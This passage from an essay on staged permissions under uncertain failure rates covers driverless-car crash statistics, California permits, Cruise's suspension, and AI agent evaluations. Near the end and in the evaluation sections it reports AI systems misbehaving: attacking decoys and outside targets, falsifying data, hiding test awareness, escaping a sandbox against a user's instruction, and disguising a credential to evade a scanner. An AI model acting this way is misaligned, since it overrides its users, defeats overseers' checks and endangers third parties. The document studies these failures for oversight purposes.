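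Koopman supports learning from deployment, but in his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) he argued that bootstrapping by relying on clean test miles or assuming that a car is "probably perfect" exposes other road users to undue risk. He proposed bootstrapping on the safety case instead, so that the argument for the car's safety has to grow stronger as the fleet expands.

His criticism applies directly to Bishop and colleagues' method, which depends on an initial belief that the car may have no dangerous faults. They agree with him that a clean record can't replace engineering evidence, but disagree with him about whether anyone can justify a number for that belief. It is hard to see how anyone could justify one for a language-model agent with broad access.

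Operators can sometimes create the rare conditions deliberately. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that physical AI systems face injected faults, conflicting sensors and poor calibration before they run unattended for longer. An operator could similarly give a coding agent a corrupted backup or a misleading error message and see whether it recovers. Such tests cover only dangers somebody has thought of. If an unforeseen failure could be catastrophic even in a small rollout, staging can't make the permission safe.

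### What to conclude after a failure

Under Bishop and colleagues' method, a single accident reduces confidence to zero. That is reasonable early on, since an accident in the first 100,000 kilometers would be alarming in a car that should have fewer than one per 100 million kilometers. Later it becomes too strict, because even a car that meets this target has about a 10% chance of an accident within ten million kilometers.

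The confidence an operator can regain depends on how detailed its records are. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. "Fidelity" here mainly means whether the records distinguish these two kinds of failure, rather than how closely a test resembles real use.

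Distinguishing between the two kinds of mistake makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it can matter a great deal after one failure. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion clean decisions before it fails. An assessor who knows which kind of mistake it made needs about ten trillion more clean decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows only that it failed would ask for about a thousandth as many. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would never make one of the two mistakes, no number of clean decisions is enough.

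The assessor may have trusted the monitor because it seemed incapable of missing a danger. One missed danger refutes that explanation for its good record, but the assessor can see this only if the log records the type of failure. These are worst-case results for invented targets, but they are a good reason to log what an agent did wrong as well as how often. Salako and Muhammad count only decisions made in similar circumstances, such as city driving on a dry day with one software version, and their results hold only until the software or the environment changes significantly.

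### Evidence after an update

AI developers may update a system several times during a rollout. If they discarded its track record after each update, they could never get beyond the early stages. But keeping the whole record could lead them to trust a bad update because earlier versions performed well.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence still counts when driving conditions change. In its example, a car with a clean winter record starts driving in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving eventually adds almost nothing.

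Even this modest credit depends on moving from harder conditions to easier ones. AI rollouts usually move from simple tasks to difficult ones, so the operator has no reason to think the new conditions are at least as favorable. The example also assumes that the car's software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work.

Bishop and colleagues suggest that a developer could still rely on the old version's record after an update if it can show convincingly that the new version is at least as safe. They caution that this is difficult for learned models, because an attempted repair may raise the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues describe a more favorable case where a car has a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, that catches most failures and stays the same while the rest of the car changes. The overall failure rate might then stay roughly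 constant, though an update can produce new failures that the subsystem doesn't catch.

Some agents modify their own prompts, memory or tools, so they may change much more often than cars do. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes freezing each new version, testing it on fresh cases and then giving it a limited trial. If the developer changes the version in response to the results, the revised version needs another fresh sample.

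Lonkar also compares each update's important abilities with those of a fixed earlier version, because small losses can accumulate. If each update may score one percentage point lower than its predecessor, 20 updates could lower the score by 20 points while passing every comparison. Lonkar has tested the statistics in a simulation but not on a real agent. Still, the fixed comparison takes little extra work and can help any developer that updates often guard against accumulated losses.

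### Pressure to keep going

Staged rollout also assumes that an operator will stop or reverse the rollout if the evidence turns bad. That becomes harder as customers come to depend on the system and investors expect growth. Bishop and colleagues note that investment and political interest have created intense pressure to authorize driverless cars. Li, Mao and Bojinov point out that the costs of delay also add up quickly for a company that releases thousands of features a year.

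A good safety culture helps, but it is weakest under heavy commercial pressure. Drug trials have a more concrete protection, which is that researchers may extend the review between groups if the plan allows for it, but need a formal amendment to shorten it. An AI operator could similarly let any safety reviewer pause a rollout but require independent approval to speed it up. It could also make each new permission expire on a set date, so that anyone who wants to keep it has to present the evidence again.

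## Controlled experiments on AI models and on those who decide

At each stage of a rollout, someone has to decide whether test results justify the next step. Researchers have run experiments to find out how much these tests reveal about AI models, and how people and models decide when they don't know how large a risk is.

### A test with no failures

In 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a new test from the hardest challenges and planted decoys in the surrounding infrastructure. A well-behaved model would leave the decoys alone however often it failed at its assigned task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for the decoys in 56% of runs, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System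 Card* (2026) reported that in an updated version of the test, Sol's rate was 59.6% and Astra's was still zero.

OpenAI gives these results as percentages, but another figure allows a rough estimate of the number of runs. In the same test, Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases. One case rounds to 0.2% only if there were about 400 to 670 runs, and several cases would require more runs. If the zero comes from the same runs, there were at least 400, and the 3/n formula gives an upper bound of about 0.75%.

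The difference between the two models is far too large to be due to chance. The bound on Astra's rate is less reliable, because it assumes that the runs were independent, but OpenAI planted only two decoy services. If a model's behavior depends entirely on the target, 400 runs amount to two observations. A model that would attack 78% of such targets would still have a 5% chance of leaving both alone.

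OpenAI warns that the zero result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, and the other tests in the system card support that warning. In one, OpenAI replayed its staff's real coding tasks with simulated tools and counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and counted the runs in which it falsified data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges and counted the runs in which it attacked outside targets.

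| Test of Astra | Runs with bad behavior | 95% range for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | 0 of at least 400 | below 0.75% |
| Replayed coding tasks | 34 of 54,218 | 0.04% to 0.09% |
| Apollo's research task | 17 of 10,000 | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| AISI, instructions forbid internet use | 2 of 500 | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| AISI, instructions don't mention the internet | 60 of 499 | 9% to 15% |

Most of these ranges are fairly narrow, but the rates differ by a factor of up to 190. The tests measure different kinds of misbehavior, so averaging their rates would be meaningless. AISI's two results are the easiest to compare, because the main difference between them was how clearly the instructions prohibited internet use, and that changed the rate thirtyfold. An operator therefore has to work out which test most resembles the permission it is considering, and repeating any one test won't help with that.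 The operator can also add explicit prohibitions to the agent's instructions, which takes almost no effort.

### Forecasting failures that tests don't show

Testers can learn more from a test with no failures if they measure how close the model came to failing. One such measure is *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model answers a particular prompt with the unwanted behavior. Testers who know this chance for many prompts can look for a pattern among the highest values and extend it to untried prompts.

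Suppose one prompt in ten has at least a 1-in-100-million chance of causing a failure, one in 100 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-100 chance. The number of zeros in the failure odds halves each time, from eight to four to two. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 has at least a 1-in-10 chance. A tester who ran 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no failures. But among a million prompts from users, the worst 100 alone should produce at least ten failures.

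*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tested a method of this kind. In each setting, every test prompt had an elicitation probability below some threshold, and the task was to forecast what share of later prompts would exceed it. The method predicted these shares well in every setting. A rival method that assumed the probabilities followed a log-normal distribution did much worse. It underestimated the highest probabilities only moderately, but this was enough to make its forecasts of their frequency far too low.

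The accuracy of such forecasts is easy to overstate, because the average absolute error is tiny when both the forecast and the true rate are tiny. A forecast of one failure in a million when the true rate is one in 10,000 is off by less than 0.01 percentage points, yet there will be 100 times as many failures as expected. For a decision about permissions, the ratio of the true rate to the forecast matters more than the absolute error.

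This experiment also forecast the probability of keywords that signal a harmful answer, because the probability of a complete harmful answer was usually too small to work with. The method requires somebody to name the behavior in advance and supply prompts like the ones users will send. It can narrow the range for a known danger, such as an agent revealing a password, but can't forecast a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

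### An expensive trial with an uncertain result

Some permissions depend on what people could do with a model's help. For example, a company may restrict a model's answers about biology because it fears that untrained people could use them to make something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) investigated this in a real laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use language models and 76 to use the internet instead. The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the core tasks of a virology procedure.

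Four people in the language-model group succeeded (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The range is so wide because only nine people succeeded. If language models doubled a success rate of 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of significance. That is more than four times as many people as took part, and each would need laboratory space and supervision. The models would also be out of date by the time such a trial finished. This trial tested mid-2025 models, and its results appeared in February 2026.

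The results on the separate tasks give some hint of a benefit. The language-model group did better on four of the five, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Among those who stayed to the end, 80% of the language-model group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. But leaving out the people who quit partly undoes the random assignment, since having a language model may affect who quits. This comparison was also one of several, which makes a chance finding more likely.

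Experiments on computer tasks are cheaper and give more precise estimates. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were about four times as high, with a 95% range from 2.6 to 6.9. This is strong evidence that models help novices answer biology questions. A regulator has more reason to care whether models help novices in a laboratory, and the study is weak evidence of that because laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

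Even if a large trial found no benefit, that finding would cover only the help its participants managed to get from the model. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaws. When another team gave the model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue, as Collman and colleagues do, that tests can show what a model is able to do but can't set an upper limit on its abilities.

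### When a model suspects a test

Test results predict behavior in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful when it can distinguish tests from real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

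Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 96% of 400 clean runs. Only the other 16 runs provide evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper bound on its failure rate in such runs rises from 0.75% to about 17%, and the tester would need 10,000 clean runs in total to bring it back to 0.75%.

A model that considers whether it is being tested won't necessarily act differently as a result. If it is just as suspicious in real use, it should behave just as well there. The worst case is a model that suspects a test when it is being tested but not in real use, because it may then behave worse in use than it did in the test.

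OpenAI checked for this in its replayed coding tasks. In 9.6% of the replays, Astra's written reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced suspicion. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record on ordinary coding work. In Apollo's tests, Astra voiced suspicion in about half of the runs at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence either way.

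Such checks miss any suspicion that the model doesn't put into words. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy research institute IAPS. Anthropic has tried to detect hidden suspicion from a model's internal activity. In 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge found that awareness of a test had influenced a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) rightly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Developers could run the same test with and without clues that it is a test, and the difference in failure rates would show how far to discount a clean result.

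Bad behavior in a test is harder to dismiss. AISI accepts that its results for Astra would be weaker evidence if the model attacked only targets that it correctly took to be simulated. But models can be wrong about whether their targets are simulated. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

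Clean and bad results therefore deserve different weight. Barnett and Thiergart write that decoy tests can reveal a badly behaved model but can never provide robust evidence of a well-behaved one. This claim is too strong for models that can't recognize the test, because their clean runs are ordinary evidence of good behavior. It is close to right for models as suspicious as Mythos 5.2, at least until someone measures the effect of that suspicion.

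### Do models ask for evidence?

AI agents may also have to decide whether to gather evidence before acting. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models 900 invented scenarios in fields such as health care and fraud detection. In each one, the model could deploy a system straight away or look at safety evidence first. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and a canceled one earned nothing. The scenarios varied in the probability and severity of a problem, how the evidence was presented, and how many points the model lost by looking at it. Each model faced each scenario five times.

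The table gives the share of runs in which the models looked at the evidence.

| Model | Overall | Negligible vs. high severity | 10% vs. 70% chance of a problem | Free vs. 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% vs. nearly 100% | nearly 100% for both | 100% vs. 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% vs. 98% | 60% vs. 81% | 100% vs. 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% vs. nearly 100% | 60% vs. 74% | 100% vs. 33% |
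| o3 | 48% | 15% vs. 89% | 40% vs. 53% | 100% vs. 18% |

The last column comes from a separate experiment on 50 scenarios. Tafveez chose some of them because the models had been easy to sway in them, so the column shows that cost can have a large effect but not how large the effect usually is.

Tafveez found that probability influenced the models much less than severity or cost did. The game's payoffs explain part of this. Suppose every problem makes the launch fail unless the model finds it and cancels. Looking at the evidence then saves 150 points whenever there is a problem, so it is worth 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10%, 60 at 40% and 105 at 70%. The evidence cost 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. A model that maximized its score would look only when the evidence cost 0 or 10 points if the chance was 10%, and at every price if the chance was 70%. Its rate of looking would rise by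 50 percentage points between the two, while none of the four models' rates rose by more than 21. But half of the severity levels described problems too small to justify canceling a launch. Probability should make little difference for those, so the ideal rise is nearer 25 percentage points. Sonnet's rate rose by almost that much, and GPT-5.5's and o3's rose by about half as much.

When the possible problem was severe, the models were more cautious than the scoring justified. Sonnet looked at the evidence in 98% of those runs, although a model that maximized its score would have skipped it when the penalty for looking was high and a problem was unlikely. This caution is defensible because the severe problem was bias against a protected group, and the scoring didn't count the harm to those people. For an operator, a model that skips evidence to avoid a penalty is more worrying than one that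 looks too often. The simplest remedy is to let the agent run safety checks without penalty or to make them compulsory.

The models' explanations were a poor guide to their decisions. Nearly all the explanations weighed expected gains against losses. Tafveez took scenarios in which Sonnet had skipped the evidence and raised the chance of a problem to 70%. Sonnet mentioned the change in over 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Presentation often had more influence. In selected cases where a model had skipped vague background records, telling it instead that a named report might exist changed 48% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. The explanations mentioned the new wording in 20% to 68% of cases.

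Every scenario stated a single probability, so this experiment doesn't test how models respond to wide uncertainty. A scenario that put the chance of a problem "somewhere between 1% and 70%" would have tested that more directly. The scenarios also told the models that evidence was available, whereas an agent at work might have to notice for itself that information was missing.

### How people price unknown odds

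Psychologists and economists have tested how people respond to unknown probabilities, and not only with Ellsberg's urns. Insurance is a useful case because its experts price risks for a living. In *Risk, ambiguity, and insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) asked economically sophisticated people, including professional actuaries, to set prices both as insurers and as customers. When a loss was unlikely, both groups' prices showed an aversion to ambiguity, and the insurers' aversion was stronger. The aversion weakened as losses became more likely, and customers preferred ambiguity when losses were very likely.

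A later experiment on American insurers, *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?*, covered floods, hurricanes and house fires. The insurers charged more when the probability was ambiguous than when it was well specified. For floods and hurricanes, they also tended to charge more when experts gave conflicting precise estimates than when the experts agreed on a range.

Some extra charge makes sense for an insurer with many similar policies. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim. It expects ten claims, but to be 99% sure of paying them all, it needs enough money for 18. If the chance is instead equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, and is the same for every policy, the insurer still expects ten claims but needs enough money for 23 to be just as sure. If its investors want a 10% return on the additional capital, the price should rise by about 5%.

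A wider range justifies a much larger price increase. If there is a 90% chance that the claim rate is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 9.1%, the insurer still expects ten claims but needs money for about 103. By the same reasoning, the price should rise by about 85%. But the uncertainty makes no difference to an insurer that sells only one such policy, because the chance of a claim is 1% in every case.

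The insurers are therefore right to be cautious, but these experiments don't show that they are cautious by the right amount. The need for capital can't explain why customers, who have no pool of policies to protect, were also averse to ambiguity. It also gives insurers no obvious reason to charge more when experts disagree than when they agree on an equally wide range. Hogarth and Kunreuther found their 1989 results incompatible with traditional economic analysis. Much of this research also relies on questionnaires. In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992), for example, Hogarth and Kunreuther asked actuaries to imagine advising a computer manufacturer. People may choose differently when their own company could lose money, or lose a customer to a cheaper rival.

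Ambiguity can even make people less careful. In *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices*, participants were more likely to buy insurance when the probability of a loss rose by an ambiguous amount. But when they couldn't buy insurance, they spent less on precautions if the probability was ambiguous than if they knew it. An AI operator who reacted the same way would insure against an agent's mistakes but spend less on backups and access controls, which limit the damage even when nobody knows the failure rate.

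## Operating records of driverless cars and software agents

Driverless cars have the longest public record of permissions that companies and regulators widened before anyone knew the failure rate. Permissions for software agents are now widening in a similar way, but faster and with much poorer records.

### California's permits

California permits self-driving cars in three stages: testing with a driver in the car, testing without one, and carrying the public. Rules for the first stage took effect in September 2014, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could issue permits for the other two from April 2018 (PropertyCasualty360, 2018). A company that runs robotaxis also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

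The early rules relied a good deal on companies' own assurances. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) had manufacturers certify that their test drivers were competent. Companies also had to report less once they had wider permissions. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, companies with testing permits had to report all crashes and every "disengagement" from automated driving, but companies with commercial deployment permits had to report neither to the DMV. A separate federal rule has required crash reports since 2021.

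In April 2026 the California DMV adopted stricter rules (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A car company must now test for 50,000 miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to carry the public. It must also submit a safety case. The DMV then has to find that the car poses no "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the rules don't define this phrase.

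The mileage requirement excludes only very dangerous cars. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. By the 3/n formula, 100,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that a car's rate is below 30 per million, or eight times the human rate. A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver has a 2% chance of driving that far without an injury crash, but one twice as dangerous has a 47% chance. The actual requirement is weaker still, because a safety driver can prevent crashes during the first half of those miles. Most of the evidence for a permit therefore has to come from the safety case.

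Simulation can supply some of the evidence about a driverless car's crash rate. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a simulator that makes dangerous situations more common than in real traffic, then corrects for this. If a type of dangerous lane change happens 1,000 times as often in the simulator, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. In *Part II*, they tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe and measured about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate it would crash about 150 times in 50,000 miles, so testing under California's mileage rule would also reveal the problem. The simulator is more useful for cars that are only slightly worse than human drivers, provided that its traffic is realistic enough.

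The new rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or weather conditions, rather than only grant or refuse a permit. Companies need a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, such as operating on new days, and each modification requires more miles and documentation. A draft of the rules, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), proposed 25,000 additional miles for cars.

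### What Waymo's record can show

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an insurer-funded research institute. Waymo announced its first million driverless miles only in early 2023, and those miles included two collisions of the kind that drivers normally report to the police (Waymo, 2023). Even a million miles without a serious injury can't rule out a serious-injury rate 14 times the human one, so Waymo was serving two cities while the range of plausible rates was still very wide.

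Uncertainty about ordinary injuries narrowed first. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles up to October 2023, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Over 7.14 million miles, that was three crashes, where human drivers would have had 20. With so few crashes, the true reduction could have been anywhere from 56% to 97%, but Waymo's advantage was already too large to attribute to chance. Serious injuries took longer to assess. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), also by Waymo's researchers, found a statistically significant reduction in them over the 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025.

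By March 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week, and by the end of June its total had reached 271.3 million miles. The table compares its crashes over that distance with those human drivers would have had. The counts are calculated from the rates and reductions Waymo publishes, and the ranges reflect only random variation in Waymo's own count.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% range) |
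|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 85% to 99% |

The human injury rate is uncertain because many drivers never report their crashes. Waymo raises that rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo's count of its own serious-injury crashes depends on police reports it can't always obtain, but if it had missed as many of these crashes as it found, the reduction would still be about 90%.

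IIHS did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, where it had driven little. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of using mileage. Its results point in the same direction, but this method can't measure how often the cars crash.

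Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's target of 275 million miles, but that target applies only to a fleet with no deaths. A single death raises it to about 435 million. If Waymo's true death rate is half the human rate, it will typically need about 1.1 billion miles to show that its rate is lower, which would take about four more years at its March 2026 pace. These distances are rough, because a proper comparison would use fatal crashes on the same streets.

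The comparison also counts crashes regardless of fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after another car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. When about three deaths are expected, a few crashes like this can determine the result.

Waymo's record is also weaker evidence for new permissions than for existing ones. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the first 5.4 million miles it drove in Atlanta. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having no such crashes over that distance. So anyone who trusts Waymo to avoid serious injuries in a new city is relying mostly on its record elsewhere. That record covers surface streets in places with little snow, so it is weak evidence of how safe Waymo would be on freeways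 or in a northern winter.

A low average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo had reported no collisions, so the fault doesn't appear in crash rates. In June, another recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo cars because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller (2026), *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Koopman and Wagner's advice to investigate near misses matters most for faults like these, which a company can fix before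 anyone gets hurt.

### Why California suspended Cruise

In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24 the state's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing.

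A single crash couldn't show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in San Francisco have a crash with serious injuries about every 2.6 million miles, so one such crash in a few million miles isn't unusual. IIHS later counted 50 Cruise crashes that a human driver would probably have reported to the police, but it couldn't calculate a rate because Cruise's mileage wasn't available.

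The DMV had better reasons than the crash rate for suspending Cruise's permits. The car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and pulled over, as designed, so other cars with the same software could have repeated the mistake. The DMV also said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise denied withholding video of the dragging, but in 2024 it admitted to filing a false report in a federal investigation. A regulator that can't trust a company's reports has to treat a wider range of failure rates as plausible.

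Under the suspension, Cruise could still test with a driver in the car, so it dropped back to an earlier stage instead of losing every permission. Cruise then paused its driverless cars nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so Cruise never rebuilt the record it needed to match Waymo's.

### The cost of waiting for better cars

California could have avoided the Cruise crash by waiting for better cars, but waiting also allows deaths that driverless cars would have prevented. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated how many lives would be saved by allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, rather than waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They repeated the comparison under hundreds of assumptions, including how fast the cars spread and improve. Early deployment saved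 more lives in nearly all the short-term comparisons and in all the long-term ones, in some cases more than half a million. Waymo cites the study in explaining why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

A simplified model with invented numbers shows where such a large difference can come from. Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, and driverless cars take over another 2% of all driving each year after they go on sale. They start out 10% safer and improve steadily until they are 90% safer 20 years later. Over 30 years, they save about 290,000 lives. If the country instead waits 20 years for cars that are 90% safer, it saves only about 40,000 lives in the same period, because those cars have had ten years to spread. The small initial advantage saves only about 110 lives in the first year. Nearly all the benefit comes from having many driverless cars on the road by the time they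 are much safer.

The main objection is that this assumes the cars will improve. If the early cars stayed only 10% safer for all 30 years, they would save about 37,000 lives, slightly fewer than waiting would. Progress could stall like this if a company already selling cars lost interest in making them safer. That is less likely if a regulator can demand improvements as a condition of each new permit.

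Another objection is that the public may not tolerate deaths caused by machines, even if human drivers would cause more. If a scandal in the fifth year led to a 20-year ban, early deployment would save only about 14,000 lives. But in this example, waiting would be the better policy only if the chance of such a ban exceeded 90%. Cruise's case suggests that a backlash can end one company's service without ending everyone's, since Waymo kept its permits.

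For the question of uncertainty, the study's more serious limitation is that it compares how safe the cars are, not how well their safety is known. When Waymo opened in Phoenix, nobody could have shown that its cars would have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A regulator that required proof of a 75% reduction would have kept out a fleet that may already have met the standard. But a car that seems 10% safer might be 50% more dangerous. If such cars did 2% of American driving, they would cause about 400 extra deaths in the first year. A pilot of a few hundred cars would cause far fewer before anyone noticed the danger, which is a good reason to deploy early but on a small scale.

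### How users extend an agent's autonomy

No agency issues stage-by-stage permits for coding agents. Users often decide for themselves, one session at a time, how much to allow. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new Claude Code users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%.

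Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each action in advance. That is plausible, but the increase doesn't prove that experienced users are more vigilant, because users who have turned approvals off must interrupt the agent to stop a bad action they could otherwise have refused.

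The agent's longest stretches of work without human input grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and early January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have been learning what the existing models could do, getting used to not checking, or giving the agent longer tasks.

Some of this trust is based on evidence. A user who has run 750 sessions knows a lot about the agent's common mistakes on that user's own projects. But even if the user saw no serious failures, the rate could be as high as 0.4% per session, and the user may have missed some. If users notice real failures as rarely as Anthropic's testers noticed planted commands, 750 sessions provide only as much evidence as about 100 in which every serious failure would be noticed, and the upper bound rises to about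 3%. That is probably too pessimistic, since a deleted file is easier to notice afterwards than a dangerous command is beforehand, though a leaked password may be harder to notice.

Dropout may also skew the comparison between new and experienced users. People whose agent deleted something important may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so a larger share of the experienced group would be people who avoided such failures. Tracking the same users after a failure or an update would be more informative. Users who trust an agent because of its record should check more closely when a new model replaces the one they know, whereas those who go on as before are trusting it mostly out of habit.

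Experience with cars gives some reason to suspect that users trust agents out of habit. IIHS warns that many drivers trust partial automation too much, though it requires them to watch the road constantly, and that the monotony of supervising it wears down their attention. Users who approve 97% of an agent's requests have a similar job. Most likely, users' trust follows the evidence about frequent, visible mistakes but is mostly habit when it comes to rare or hidden ones.

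### Failures that appear only in long runs

Even a careful user's experience may not carry over to longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to it and found misbehavior that the company's existing tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them to a public code repository. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and submitted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their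 entries.

More tests of the old kind wouldn't have revealed this. If OpenAI had run 3,000 clean tests of ten minutes each, they would have added up to 500 hours of operation, but none would have lasted long enough for an escape that takes an hour. Miles are easier to add up because a car's thousandth mile is usually much like its first. But an agent that has failed at something for an hour may try things it wouldn't have tried in the first ten minutes.

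In another case, a scanner that detected a credential blocked the model. The model disguised the credential and carried on, stating that it did this to get around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately wasn't enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that no user would have approved.

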